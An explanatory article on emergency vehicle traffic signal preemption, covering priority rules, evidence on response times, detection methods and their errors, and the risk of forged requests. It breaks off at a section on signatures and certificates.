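# Automated routing and signal priority for emergency vehicles: safety requirements and open problems

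## How traffic signals give way to emergency vehicles

Emergency vehicle preemption interrupts a traffic signal's normal operation so that an approaching fire engine, ambulance or police car gets a green light while crossing traffic gets a red one. Cities have used vehicle-activated versions since the late 1960s. For most of that time, the equipment mainly detected a vehicle and changed the lights at the next junction. Newer systems also use dispatch records, satellite positioning and central computers, and researchers are working on software that would choose the vehicle's route and retime the signals at many junctions together.

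Cities install preemption to save time and prevent collisions. On U.S. 1 in Fairfax County, Virginia, signals ran on a 180-second cycle at rush hour, and the main road had a green light for about two thirds of the cycle at major junctions. A fire engine on the main road could meet a red light lasting about a minute, behind a queue 12 to 18 vehicles deep across three lanes. The Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Signal Preemption for Emergency Vehicles* (2006), a study of three American sites, put the saving there at 30 to 45 seconds per junction. The same study cites St. Paul, Minnesota, which equipped 285 of its 308 signals within a decade. Crashes involving emergency vehicles there fell from eight in 1967 to an average of 3.3 a year in the later part of that decade. These numbers are small, and 1967 was the worst year in the series, so chance could account for part of the fall.

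### Phases, the controller and the conflict monitor

Engineers divide the traffic at a junction into phases, which are sets of movements that receive green at the same time. At a simple crossroads, one phase might serve straight-ahead traffic on the main road, another the left turns off it, and a third the side street. One run through the sequence is a cycle. The *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* (Federal Highway Administration, 2023), the American national standard for signals, includes in each phase the green, the yellow change and the red clearance, a short period when all signals are red. The yellow and all-red give traffic time to stop or leave the junction, so ending a phase takes several seconds, even in an emergency.

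The signal controller is the computer in the roadside cabinet that times and switches the lights. It follows a stored timing plan, which it often adjusts when detectors register waiting cars or pedestrians. On busy roads, engineers synchronise neighbouring controllers to a common clock and set each green to start slightly later than the last, so that a group of cars leaving one signal reaches the next on green.

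A separate device, the conflict monitor, guards against controller faults. It checks for improper voltages and contradictory signals, and makes the junction's signals flash if conflicting movements show green together. California's transport department requires every signal to have a monitor circuit that can start the flashing, which must continue even if the controller is switched off (Caltrans, 2026). In Texas, TxDOT's *Traffic Signals Manual* requires an all-red flash for every malfunction the monitor detects.

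The monitor protects only against conflicting lights. If the system grants preemption to the wrong vehicle or the wrong approach, the lights still follow a normal sequence, so the monitor does not react.

### Preemption and signal priority

Traffic signals can favour one vehicle over other traffic through either preemption or signal priority. In preemption, the controller leaves its normal timing plan and enters a special mode, regardless of the current point in the cycle. With signal priority, the controller keeps to its plan and stays coordinated with neighbouring signals, but adjusts the timing slightly, for example by extending a green or ending a red early.

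Preemption is older than signal priority, and engineers first developed it for signals near railway crossings. According to the National Academies' *Preferential Treatment*, a chapter of the American *Signal Timing Manual*, a few bus operators tried preemption but largely gave it up because the frequent interruptions disrupted traffic along the whole road. Signal priority grew out of that experience. It disrupts other road users less, and transit agencies limit its use. In MnDOT's *Systems Engineering Analysis for Standard Traffic Signal Concept of Operations* (2020), which describes how Minnesota's standard signal should work, a bus usually has to be a few minutes behind schedule before it may request priority.

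The same hardware can serve both emergency vehicles and buses. In Fairfax County, fire engines and buses carried the same type of optical emitter, but the buses used a low-priority setting that yielded to any emergency request. Under TxDOT's *Preemption by Emergency Vehicles*, railway preemption always overrides emergency-vehicle preemption.

### One preemption from start to finish

Suppose a fire engine is approaching a junction where the side street has the green. A conventional system sends a priority request, the message requesting signal preemption, when the engine reaches the check-in point, a fixed place before the stop line. Depending on the equipment, the system may send the request once or continuously while the vehicle is approaching. The check-in point must be far enough away to give the controller time to finish with competing traffic, but the further out the vehicle is, the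 harder it is to predict when it will arrive.

In the installations that the National Academies describe, the detector signals the controller only by closing an electrical contact, which carries no arrival time. Older controllers therefore start serving the request at once. More advanced controllers can use estimated arrival and departure times if they receive them.

The controller then selects a transition. If the northbound approach were already green, the controller would hold it. Because the side street has the green, the controller ends that green early, runs the yellow and the red clearance, and gives green to the fire engine's approach. The national standard, which Roundabout Tech's *Part 4F Steady Stop and Go Operation of Traffic Control Signals* reproduces, forbids shortening the yellow in this transition. The lights end up in a state set by one of a small number of preemption plans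 that an engineer programmed beforehand. There are typically six or more plans, of which two might be for trains and four for emergency vehicles.

Once the fire engine has a green light, the controller holds it. Traffic movements that do not conflict with the fire engine's path can continue. In some systems, a detector at a check-out point beyond the junction cancels the request when the vehicle passes, which ends the hold. With the continuous optical, audio or radio calls that MnDOT describes, the signal typically stops receiving the request once the vehicle has gone through. A programmed time limit can also end the hold if no cancellation comes.

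The last stage is recovery, in which the controller first serves the phases the engineer has marked as needing relief, often the side street that lost its green, and then returns to normal operation. Getting back into step with the neighbouring signals can take one to five cycles. A fire engine needs the junction for well under a minute, but at Fairfax County's 180-second rush-hour setting, resynchronising would take three to fifteen minutes.

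That figure measures how long the signals take to return to coordination, but drivers on the side street may be affected for much less time. In a fact sheet on preemption, the Federal Highway Administration cites a Virginia Tech finding that the average preemption lasted 25 seconds and that its effects on side streets usually cleared within one cycle. Both findings can be true because a queue can disperse well before the signals are coordinated again. The longer figure matters more near fire stations and hospitals, where the next request may arrive before the signals have recovered from the last one.

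### From optical emitters to cloud services

As early as 1929, the American Engineering Council recommended that coordinated signals be able to split into small units when fire engines were responding to a call. Several cities later built pre-programmed "green waves", in which the signals along a fixed route turned green one after another. The route depended on the engine's station and destination, and the scheme works only if the engine keeps to it.

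Vehicle-mounted emitters removed that restriction in the late 1960s. A light on the vehicle's roof flashed at a detector on the signal, and each junction responded as the vehicle approached. 3M, which sold the Opticom optical system, installed it around its headquarters in St. Paul. *Global Traffic Technologies Celebrates 50 Years of Opticom Traffic Signal Priority Technology*, a vendor's account in Mass Transit, quotes a retired police commander who used to take visiting officers to lunch in an equipped car so that they would "see nothing but green lights". Later systems detected sirens or used radio. By the mid-2000s, American agencies had preemption equipment on more than 30,000 signals, about a fifth of those in the 78 largest metropolitan areas.

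Satellite positioning brought a larger change because a vehicle that continuously reports its location does not need a dedicated detector at every junction. The Federal Highway Administration distinguishes vehicle-based preemption, in which a transmitter on the vehicle signals a receiver at each junction, from system-based preemption, in which a central traffic computer tracks the vehicle and sends the requests. It calls the system-based approach more reliable and cheaper, and reports that San Jose, California, paid about $8 million less for it than a hardware-based alternative covering fewer junctions would have cost. The administration gives no comparable measurement for reliability, and it notes that agencies still use the vehicle-based approach widely.

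Some cities now buy the central software as a cloud service. In Kyle, Texas, the police department began with 19 junctions and 50 vehicles, and according to the City of Kyle's *Kyle Police Department Deploys Opticom Traffic Signal Preemption Technology*, the fire department then added 15 vehicles and the regional ambulance service 22. The City of Detroit's *Notice to Proceed* (2026) permitted a cloud pilot in May 2026. The city's *Miovision Detroit EVP Pilot Risk Assessment* (2026) describes a plan to use tracking hardware that the fire engines already carry. The cloud service authenticates each request and passes it to the signal controller in the cabinet at the junction, which still changes the lights. This requires little or no new equipment in the vehicle or at the roadside.

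### Four decisions that software could take over

In the conventional sequence, people or fixed settings make nearly all the decisions. Software could take over four of them: whether a vehicle should get priority, when to request it, which route to take, and how to run the surrounding signals. A product may automate only one of these, so calling preemption "automated" is ambiguous unless the claim specifies which decisions the software makes.

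With an optical emitter, the crew in effect decides whether the vehicle should get priority. The emitter operates together with the emergency lights, and a code unique to the vehicle guards against unauthorised use, but the code does not indicate how serious the call is. A link to computer-aided dispatch, the software dispatchers use to assign vehicles to calls, can supply that information. The Federal Highway Administration describes traffic management systems that can register when a dispatcher has sent a vehicle to a high-priority emergency. Miovision, which now sells Opticom, offers one function that restricts preemption to such vehicles and another that ranks competing vehicles by class. Software can therefore apply an eligibility rule automatically, but it relies on the priority the dispatch centre has already given the call. The product listing does not show how many cities have turned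 the restriction on.

Among systems in service, the most automated decision is when to send the request. System-based preemption sets a virtual boundary, called a geofence, around each junction and sends the request when the vehicle crosses it, taking account of live speed and distance. A fixed check-in point triggers the request at the same distance whatever the vehicle's speed. If that point is 300 metres from the stop line, a fire engine reaches the line in about 22 seconds at 30 miles an hour but 67 seconds at 10, so the slower engine holds up the side street about 45 seconds longer than it needs to.

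Dispatch software can recommend a route, but the crew may take any other. Every junction has its own geofence, so the signals respond wherever the vehicle goes. This is an improvement on the old green waves, but a junction receives its request only when the vehicle is already close. Software that relied on the planned route might start clearing a queue several junctions ahead, but it might also clear the wrong street if the driver turned off. The case for linking routing to signal control therefore depends largely on how often crews would follow the planned route.

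Systems in service mostly control the surrounding signals locally and by fixed rules. Each controller handles its own request and returns to coordination independently. The more advanced systems in ADOT's *PS03*, Arizona's outline of preemption services, are a partial exception because they clear queues and hold conflicting phases to help the vehicle through. Another is controllers that can choose their recovery phases according to which movement has the longest delay. Planning for several requests at once was still an emerging practice when the National Academies described it, because most controllers could not do it.

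Software that picks a route and retimes a group of junctions to suit it is still a research subject, as are learned controllers for emergency vehicles, which use a trained model instead of hand-written rules. The Federal Highway Administration mentions neither in its summary of what system-based preemption can do.

### What the driver still has to judge

The driver of an emergency vehicle decides whether to enter each junction. At a red signal, the driver must slow or stop and then proceed cautiously, even with signal preemption. The Federal Highway Administration warned in its 2006 study that "a green light is not guaranteed" and that drivers must be ready to stop. The green may come late because pedestrians are still crossing. It may not come at all if a train has priority at the junction, or if another emergency vehicle on the crossing street requested a green first, since controllers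 typically serve the first request they receive.

Some signals have a small white confirmation light that shows an emergency driver whether preemption has worked. Minnesota is one of only a few states that require these lights, according to MnDOT. Elsewhere, a driver may have only the ordinary signal to rely on. Even with a confirmed green, the driver still has to look for cars that have not stopped. The 2006 study therefore recommends teaching the limits of preemption in both initial driver training and regular refreshers.

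## Deciding which vehicles get priority and who goes first

Preemption takes green time from other traffic, so a city needs a rule for which vehicles may request it and on which calls. The signals also need a rule for which vehicle goes first when two request it at once. Both rules depend partly on how much a saved minute helps, which medical researchers have measured much better for some emergencies than for others.

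### What a saved minute is worth

The best evidence concerns cardiac arrest outside hospital. Goto, Funada and Goto (2018), in *Relationship Between Emergency Medical Services Response Time and Bystander Intervention in Patients*, analysed data on 553,426 adults in a Japanese national registry. After adjusting for age, heart rhythm, bystander help and other factors, they found that each extra minute between the emergency call and the ambulance's arrival was associated with 11% lower odds of the main outcome, survival for one month with at most moderate brain disability.

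The absolute effect is small because only about 2% of the patients had the good outcome. If the link is causal, arriving a minute sooner would raise that figure from about 2.0% to 2.2%, or roughly two more patients per thousand. The same calculation for survival in any condition gives about four per thousand. Sund (2013), in *Developing an analytical tool for evaluating EMS system design changes*, simulated ambulance journeys in Stockholm and found a larger effect, with a minute's saving raising survival from 3.9% to 4.6%, or seven per thousand. *Influence of advanced life support response time on out-of-hospital cardiac arrest patient outcomes*, a study of 4,278 cases in Taipei, found that each minute's delay in the advanced life support crew's arrival cut the chance of survival by 7%.

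Response time is only one influence on survival. In the Japanese registry, 15.8% of patients whom a bystander had defibrillated had the good outcome, against 1.6% of those who got no bystander help. The defibrillated patients were younger and more often had a treatable heart rhythm, but their odds were still nearly five times as high after adjustment. *Shortening Ambulance Response Time Increases Survival in Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Holmén, Herlitz and colleagues, 2020) notes that Swedish ambulance response times doubled over 30 years while survival rose substantially. Even so, among more than 20,000 Swedish patients, those who waited longer for an ambulance were less likely to survive, according to a summary in *Spotlight on Research*.

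Tanaka, Yamada and colleagues (2017), in *The Fast Emergency Vehicle Pre-emption System*, studied signal preemption in Kanazawa, Japan. The city gradually replaced its old ambulances with ones whose infrared beacons could influence 48 signals on 12.6 km of main roads. Across 1,161 cardiac arrests, the median response time was 327 seconds with the beacon and 381 without. Among patients who received neither a breathing tube nor adrenaline before reaching hospital, one-year survival was 7.0% with the beacon and 2.8% without.

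A saving of 54 seconds probably cannot explain so large a gap. Tanaka and colleagues also estimated that each second of response time changed the odds of survival by about 0.2%. Over 54 seconds, that compounds to roughly 11%, which would raise survival from 2.8% to 3.1%. They acknowledge that the time saving may be too small. The beacon-equipped ambulances were also newer, so other improvements in care over the eight years could have contributed.

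An earlier analysis of the first seven years found a much smaller effect. In *Implementation of the FAST emergency vehicle pre-emption system may improve the outcomes*, Inaba, Tanaka and colleagues (2011) found that the odds of one-year survival were 31% higher with the beacon than without it, compared with about three times as high in the later subgroup. They saw the improvement only in the central area, where the signals could respond to the beacons. This difference between areas is better evidence that the signals helped than the headline survival figures are.

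Studies of injured patients conflict on whether longer prehospital times are linked to death, even when they use the same national registry. *Prehospital times and outcomes for hypotensive trauma patients in Sweden* (Limbäck, Lapidus and Bäckström, 2026) covered 3,740 people with dangerously low blood pressure, a quarter of whom died within 30 days. Every ten extra minutes between emergency dispatch and arrival at hospital was associated with 5.1% higher odds of death, a result that was barely statistically significant. *Prehospital time intervals for trauma patients according to population density levels in Sweden* (Lundberg, Lapidus and Bäckström, 2025) found no such link among 14,538 trauma patients after adjusting for injury severity and other factors. Most of those patients had minor injuries, so both results could be right if time matters mainly for people who are bleeding heavily.

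Studies of road crashes tend to find larger effects:

- Byrne (2019), in *Association between emergency medical service response time and motor vehicle crash mortality*, compared more than 2,000 counties. Crash death rates were 46% higher where ambulances took 12 minutes or more than where they took under seven.
- Huang, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of emergency medical service response time on fatality risk of freeway crashes*, found that the odds of death on one Chinese motorway rose 2.6% with each extra minute, which compounds to about 29% over ten minutes.
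- A Spanish study of over 1,400 crashes, which *Prehospital Care Post-Road-Crash* cites, linked a ten-minute reduction to a one-third lower probability of death.

Factors such as remote roads and distant hospitals can both slow ambulances and make crashes deadlier. Byrne adjusted for several of these factors, but a comparison of counties cannot show what would have happened to an individual patient had the ambulance arrived sooner.

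Hansen, Nielsen and colleagues (2025) are more sceptical than most of these researchers. Their review, *Association of ambulance and helicopter response times with patient survival*, is the broadest, covering 115 studies, only two of them randomised trials, and they rated the certainty of the evidence very low. When they pooled 27 cardiac arrest studies, they found no clear association between response time and survival, but results varied so much between studies that the average means little. The largest study in the review had 182,895 patients, so the much bigger Japanese analysis was not included. Hansen and colleagues also warn that if the sickest patients get the fastest ambulances, speed will appear to do less good than it does.

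Their review gives no separate estimate for calls that are not time-critical. Three quarters of its studies concerned cardiac arrest, and its "miscellaneous" group consists of studies that did not specify a diagnosis. A designer should not apply a cardiac arrest figure to a patient with a broken wrist. That patient gains a shorter wait, but giving the ambulance priority interrupts other traffic as much as it would for a cardiac arrest.

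### Which vehicles, calls and trips qualify

The simplest rule decides eligibility by emergency service. City of Winnipeg's *Giving emergency vehicles the green light* describes a 2024 pilot that put devices in both the fire and the paramedic vehicles at one station. Brigham City, Utah, also equipped both services, a change prompted by an ambulance crash, according to KSL's *Brigham City emergency response times now faster, safer, thanks to new tech*. In Kyle, Texas, the police had the equipment first. Local history and budgets seem to shape these choices at least as much as any ranking of medical need.

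A rule based on call grade follows the medical evidence more closely, but someone has to set the grade. At the Wilmington Fire Department in North Carolina, the officer in charge of each crew chooses the response code based on the alarm information, time of day, traffic and weather. Where the preemption emitter comes on with the emergency lights, the officer's choice also determines whether the signals change. Linking preemption to dispatch software moves the decision to the call-taker, who has not seen the patient either but can apply one standard across the city. The link must also transmit changes of grade, because a second caller may report that a fire is out or that a patient has stopped breathing. Software that grades calls itself raises legal questions, which belong in the discussion of approval.

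The third choice is whether an ambulance keeps its priority on the way to hospital. In a cardiac arrest, the crew can start treatment on arrival, so the outward trip matters most. A patient who is bleeding internally may need a surgeon, so the trip to hospital matters too. Among the Swedish patients with low blood pressure, the median response took 11 minutes and the drive to hospital 15.

Kanazawa's ambulances were no faster on the way to hospital with the beacon than without it. Tanaka and colleagues suggest this is because crews do not always go to the nearest hospital, so transport times vary widely, whereas dispatchers always send the nearest ambulance. That result is weak evidence about whether preemption would help a particular patient. Once the crew has examined the patient, it knows more than the dispatcher did, so a sensible system would let it raise or lower the priority grade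 before leaving for hospital.

### Richmond's fire engines and ambulances

Richmond, Virginia, plans to equip its fire engines and regional buses with signal-control technology by spring 2027, but not its ambulances or police cars, according to Parker's *Va. city rolls out green-light technology for fire trucks, not ambulances* (August 2026). The City of Richmond's *City to deploy cutting-edge advanced transportation management software to boost transit reliability* (2025) says that up to 150 of the city's 490 signalised junctions will get the technology first. Fire engines will be able to preempt the signals, while buses will get only signal priority. A federal grant of $1.9 million and an equal sum from the city pay for the system.

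Jensen Gavulic, a city spokesperson, told Parker that ambulances and police cars were left out of the initial phase because of "available funding and the city's approach to rolling out this new technology", and that the city could add them later. Gavulic did not argue that ambulances need the technology less. Starting with a small fleet might also make faults easier to find and produce fewer competing requests.

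Chip Decker, who runs the Richmond Ambulance Authority, has been asking for preemption since 2009, according to Lazarus (2022). Neighbouring Chesterfield and Henrico counties began making it standard in fire engines and ambulances in 2000. Decker told Parker that when a Richmond ambulance meets a red light, it stops, switches off its emergency lights and waits for green, to avoid pushing other drivers into the junction. He said the ambulances average 23 miles an hour, and that he thought the issue was a matter of life or death.

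The survival evidence supports Decker on who should come first. The benefit of saving a minute is best documented for cardiac arrest, which ambulance crews treat. The argument is weaker if fire crews often arrive first with a defibrillator, because preemption for fire engines would then help some of the same patients. Sund's Stockholm model included such an arrangement.

Including ambulances would have downsides, although Decker said he saw none. Every added fleet interrupts the side streets more often and makes it more likely that two vehicles will need priority at the same junction at once. The extra cost may be modest, however. The system uses the vehicles' own satellite positioning, so ambulances could share the roadside equipment the city is already buying for fire engines.

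It is unclear how much of Richmond's system involves AI. Econolite's *Citywide Transit Signal Priority and Emergency Vehicle Preemption Solution* (2025), the vendor's project page, advertises "AI-driven routing and timing". The city's announcement describes signals that detect an approaching fire engine and turn green, which fixed rules can do. Econolite published its page in July 2025, before the city had begun designing the system, so the page can't show how the system performs.

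### When two vehicles want the same junction

The Texas Department of Transportation allows several preemptions at one junction and requires engineers to give each one a priority. It sets only the railway's rank, so local engineers decide the order among emergency vehicles. A controller can serve requests in the order they arrive, or it can sort them into tiers, for example by service or call grade, and let a higher tier displace a lower one. With joint optimisation, software uses each vehicle's expected arrival time to compare the possible orders and picks the one with the least total delay, perhaps giving some vehicles' delay more weight.

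Suppose a fire engine is heading east and an ambulance north towards the same junction, both at 30 miles an hour. Each requests a green light from 300 metres away, about 22 seconds from the stop line. The engine's request arrives at time zero and the ambulance's four seconds later, so the engine would reach the line at 22 seconds and the ambulance at 26. The eastbound road starts with a green light. Switching the green to the other road takes six seconds (four of yellow and two of all-red), and each vehicle needs three seconds to clear the junction. No pedestrians are crossing, and both drivers wait for green.

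| Rule | What the fire engine's driver sees | What the ambulance's driver sees |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | Green all the way; no wait | Red until 31 seconds; waits 5 seconds |
| Tiers, with the ambulance ranked higher | Green turns yellow at 4 seconds and red at 8, then green again at 35; waits 13 seconds | Red turns green at 10 seconds; no wait |
| Joint optimisation, with equal weights | Green all the way; no wait | Red until 31 seconds; waits 5 seconds |

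Letting the ambulance go first causes more total delay because the engine arrives first and has to wait for the ambulance to pass and for the lights to change back. An optimiser would choose that order only if it weighted each second of the ambulance's delay more than 2.6 times as heavily as a second of the engine's (13 divided by 5). That weight might be justified if the ambulance is going to a cardiac arrest and the engine to an automatic fire alarm. The medical studies can't determine the weight because they don't measure the value of a minute at a fire, so someone in the city has to choose it and be accountable for the choice.

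In this example, joint optimisation gives the same result as first come, first served. The two rules give different results when the first vehicle to send a request is not the first to arrive. If heavy traffic slows the engine to 15 miles an hour, it needs about 45 seconds to reach the line. A first-come controller would hold the eastbound green for it, and the ambulance would wait about 28 seconds. An optimiser could let the ambulance through and return the green to the engine at 35 seconds, ten seconds before the engine arrives, so neither would wait. This works only if the arrival estimates are good. If they keep changing, the software may keep reversing its decision, which would waste six seconds each time.

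A tiered system can also take the green from a vehicle that is too close to the junction to stop comfortably. In the table, the engine's driver loses the green about 245 metres from the junction, with plenty of room to stop. If the ambulance had sent its request 15 seconds later, perhaps because it had just turned onto the road, the engine would have been only about 45 metres away when its light turned yellow, and its driver would have had to brake hard or cross on yellow. A tiered system therefore needs a cut-off point beyond which another emergency vehicle can no longer take the green.

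Under any of these rules, the emergency driver who isn't given priority sees an ordinary red light. It could mean that another emergency vehicle has priority, that the request never arrived, or that the green is late. Confirmation lights can help, but they are optional in Arizona, where ADOT's *Emergency Vehicle Preemption* (2021) allows them if the local agency asks for them and the regional traffic engineer agrees in writing. A message in the cab that another emergency vehicle is crossing would be more informative.

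### Why trains come first

The order of priority among emergency vehicles is debatable, but the railway clearly ranks above them all. Many signalised junctions are close to a level crossing. When the light beyond the tracks is red, cars can queue back across the rails, and a train cannot steer around them or stop quickly. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Traffic signal preemption*, the main purpose of railway preemption is to clear those cars by giving their road a green light before the train arrives. The administration says this request should always keep the highest priority.

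Giving an emergency vehicle a green light can create a queue across a nearby railway crossing. When a fire engine on a road parallel to the tracks gets a green light, cars that have just crossed the tracks on the intersecting road face a red light, and those behind them may stop on the rails. If a train approaches, the controller has to end the fire engine's green, show yellow and then red in all directions, and release the queued cars. The fire engine's driver may not understand why the light changed, because there is no train ahead. The railway request takes priority because the fire engine loses perhaps a minute, whereas a train hitting a stopped car could kill its occupants.

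Engineers have to allow enough time to clear vehicles off the tracks before the train arrives. With simultaneous preemption, the traffic signal is notified of the train at the same moment as the crossing's own lights and gates start. With advance preemption, it is notified earlier, which requires detecting the train further away and costs more. The Federal Railroad Administration recommends considering advance preemption where the signal needs longer to clear the tracks. It also cites a Southern California guideline that adds one second for every ten feet to be cleared beyond the first 35, so a 75-foot stretch would need four extra seconds. If the timing is wrong, drivers can get stuck on the tracks, which engineers call a preemption trap.

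Software that weighs several requests together has to treat the railway's request as a fixed constraint. If the request were only a large number in the delay calculation, enough emergency vehicles waiting on the other road could outweigh it.

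## Detecting the vehicle and checking that the request is real

Every kind of preemption starts with detecting an emergency vehicle. If the equipment misses the vehicle, its driver meets an ordinary red light, which crews have to be ready for anyway. If it registers a vehicle that isn't coming, or places a real one on the wrong road, the controller stops traffic that should be moving. A forged request can cause the same errors.

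### Light, sound and cameras

An optical emitter's infrared flashes have a range of 1,800 feet (about 550 metres), according to HMP Global Learning Network's article for ambulance crews, *Emergency vehicle driving and traffic preemption*. An ambulance travelling at 30 miles an hour covers that distance in 41 seconds, and the transmission delay is negligible. But the detector needs a clear line of sight, which a bend, a tree or a tall lorry can block. The City of Calgary's *16 Avenue North V2I Test Bed* (2021) reports that the Canadian city used infrared equipment for many years but, because of this limitation, no longer installs it as standard. Obstructions also often cut off bus-priority requests around Las Vegas, according to the Regional Transportation Commission of Southern Nevada's *Safer, Smarter, Faster* (2025).

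The drawback of the long range is that every equipped junction within it responds, including those beyond the street where the ambulance is about to turn off.

Siren detectors don't need a clear view of the vehicle, but buildings muffle and reflect sound, and traffic noise can drown it out. *Emergency Vehicles Audio Detection and Localization in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports the accuracy of a two-microphone system for driverless cars. At 10 to 50 metres, the system detected 99.16% of sirens, with a processing delay of at most 50 milliseconds. The median error was 9.3 metres in distance and 9.6 degrees in direction. The mean direction error was twice the median, so some readings must have been far worse. At a crossroads, where the approaches are 90 degrees apart, an error of more than about 45 degrees would point to the wrong approach.

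Those figures don't transfer easily to a traffic signal. A fire engine 50 metres away at 30 miles an hour arrives in under four seconds, but the yellow and all-red intervals typically take about six. A roadside detector must therefore work at much longer distances, where the siren is fainter. The 99% figure also reflects only missed sirens, not other sounds that the software mistook for a siren.

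Cameras need a line of sight too, and they can fail in darkness, glare or heavy rain. The Las Vegas project used AI to analyse video from 20 junctions. It was 92.2% accurate at counting vehicles, and 97.6% of the red-light violations and near misses it flagged were real. Neither figure measures how well it would recognise emergency vehicles, which is harder to do reliably because they are rare. If 20,000 vehicles a day pass through a junction and ten of them are answering emergency calls, software that wrongly flags one ordinary vehicle in a thousand would make about 20 false requests a day, twice the number of real ones. The same calculation applies to a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together.

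The Las Vegas system also lacked failure alerts, and equipment faults distorted its data on red-light running. In a preemption system, a failed camera would detect no emergency vehicles, just like a working camera on a day without emergencies. Cameras are therefore more useful for confirming a request than for making one.

### Positions sent by radio or through the cloud

One system in Calgary sends the vehicle's satellite position over a 2.4 GHz radio link, which has a long range and needs no line of sight to the traffic signal. It also uses the vehicle's turn indicator to request green lights around the corner instead of straight ahead. But the link is one-way, so the crew gets no reply.

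Calgary later tried standard vehicle-to-infrastructure messages with four fire department vehicles at 14 junctions. The vehicle sends a signal request message, and the junction can answer with a signal status message. Direct radio communication typically takes about 15 milliseconds and reaches 300 metres, often much further. Buildings and tree canopies weaken the radio signal. Large vehicles can also weaken it, though Roy, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Emergency Vehicle Preemption Strategies using Machine Learning to Optimize Traffic Operations*, expect modern radio standards to cope with them.

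Calgary's engineers thought the newer system might save less time than the older radio, partly because its range could be shorter. The vehicle could also make a request only inside the area covered by the junction's digital map, which began just after the previous junction. Most signals on the road are 300 to 400 metres apart, so at 30 miles an hour the controller would get 22 to 30 seconds' notice. One of the vehicle units was wired incorrectly, and the tape holding an antenna failed within two months.

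Vehicles and junctions also need compatible messages. SAE International's *V2X Communications Message Set Dictionary* (2024) defines the formats and restores compatibility with the 2020 version. SAE International's *Minimum Requirements to Support Traffic Signal Priority and Preemption* (2025) specifies how vehicles and junctions exchange request and status messages, and how a junction announces that it accepts requests. The ISO specification (2019) includes identifiers for the message, the junction and the approach. Most of the controllers on Calgary's test road were too old for this kind of communication, so the city replaced them.

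In 2020, American regulators reserved the remaining transport spectrum for C-V2X, a cellular-based standard, instead of the older short-range radio that Calgary tested. The University of Michigan's transport research institute, UMTRI, has announced a C-V2X system for 12 junctions and ten fire department vehicles in Ann Arbor.

A cloud service receives positions over the mobile network, so only network coverage limits its range, but every link adds delay. The City of Surprise, Arizona (2024), reported in a conference presentation that its fire vehicles' existing tracker was too slow and updated too rarely. If a tracker updated every ten seconds, a vehicle travelling at 30 miles an hour would move 134 metres between reports. Nearby Mesa built a feed that combines position and dispatch status every second, which reduces that distance to 13 metres at the same speed. Surprise bought new mobile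 routers that send positions only when the lights and sirens are on. Such equipment need not be expensive. NOCoE's *FDOT NTCIP Based Emergency Vehicle Preemption* (2025) puts the cost of a cellular system in Seminole County, Florida, at $650 per fire vehicle.

Getting access to dispatch data can be harder than transmitting it. The Las Vegas project was meant to include cloud-based preemption. After six months of discussions with the city's fire department, the agency learned that the county's fire department held the dispatch-system account. Then the dispatch company stopped giving new customers access to its old data interface while it built a replacement. The agency dropped preemption from the pilot, but it still plans to introduce it at about 1,040 junctions.

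Cloud systems have less roadside equipment that can break. In Harris County, Texas, flooding from Hurricane Harvey damaged about a quarter of the junctions, and the old preemption system had no central monitoring. Firehouse's *Miovision, Harris County, TX, Emergency Service Districts to Upgrade 437 Intersections* describes a cloud replacement that reports a failed junction within minutes, though a cloud service can also go down.

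| Detection method | Typical missed detection | Typical false detection |
|---|---|---|
| Optical emitter | A bend, tree or lorry hides the emitter | A junction beyond the vehicle's turn responds |
| Siren sound | Traffic noise drowns out the siren | The siren is on another street, or its echo comes from the wrong side |
| Satellite position by radio | Tall buildings block the satellites or the radio | The reported position is on a neighbouring road |
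| Position through a cloud service | The update arrives too late | The vehicle has already turned off, or the call is over |
| Standard request message | The vehicle's certificate has expired, or its message version is incompatible | The junction's map assigns the position to the wrong approach |
| Camera | Rain, darkness or another vehicle hides it | An ambulance is passing but not answering a call |

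### How a ten-metre error turns the wrong approach green

Suppose a main road and a service road run east side by side, with their centre lines 18 metres apart, and enter the same signalised junction. They have separate signal phases because drivers turning right from the main road cross the path of traffic going straight on the service road. The preemption software places the boundary between the two roads nine metres from each centre line.

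A fire engine is on the service road, which has a green light. Nearby buildings reflect the satellite signals, so the receiver reports a position ten metres too far north, one metre over the boundary. The software therefore requests a green light for the main road. The controller ends the service road's green, runs the yellow and all-red, and gives the main road a green light. Preemption has left the engine worse off, because it now faces a red light while drivers beside it have a green light to turn across its path.

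The conflict monitor would not react, and checking the engine's speed and heading would not help either, since they fit both roads.

The risk depends heavily on the receiver's accuracy. If sideways errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of five metres, about one reading in 28 will be more than nine metres off in the wrong direction. With a standard deviation of three metres, it is about one in 740. Averaging several readings helps less when a reflection shifts them all the same way.

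Software can reduce the risk by tracking which road the engine turned onto earlier. If the position is still ambiguous, it can wait for better readings. Waiting for another 100 metres at 30 miles an hour shortens the notice by about seven seconds, which is usually better than stopping traffic on the engine's own road. Map errors need a different remedy because they recur on every trip. The Las Vegas project found misaligned geofences during its checks, so engineers should drive each approach before turning the system on.

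Blind and partially sighted people who tried a crossing app on Calgary's test road warned that a phone's satellite positioning might be accurate enough to find the junction but not to tell which crossing the user was facing. A vehicle receiver with a roof antenna should be more accurate, but it too must identify the approach as well as the junction.

### What a forged request could do

A forged request could stop cross traffic for no reason, and repeated forgeries could keep the signals along a whole road uncoordinated, though they would not normally give conflicting traffic green lights at the same time. A forger could also hold a real ambulance at a red light if the junction serves the first request it receives. In a replay attack, someone records a genuine request and retransmits it later, without needing to decode it.

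US federal law (*18 USC 39*) punishes unauthorised use of a preemption transmitter with up to six months in prison, and selling one to an unauthorised user with up to a year. The law may deter some people, but the equipment still has to distinguish real requests from false ones.

An optical emitter's identity code does not prevent replay if it never changes, because a recording of the flashes would contain the code too. *Traffic preemption system signal validation method* (Schwartz, 2007), a patent belonging to Global Traffic Technologies, which used to sell Opticom, describes encrypting the code with a key that changes over time, so that an old recording stops working. The patent does not show how many junctions use this design. American agencies largely make their own decisions about encrypting preemption data because the national signal manual lacks guidance on it, according to MAG's *Emergency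 Vehicle Preemption State of the Practice*, a study of the Phoenix region. Dispatchers in that region send the nearest vehicle regardless of city boundaries, so if a city's signals accepted only its own codes, they would reject requests from neighboring cities' fire engines.

### Signatures, certificates and dispatch records

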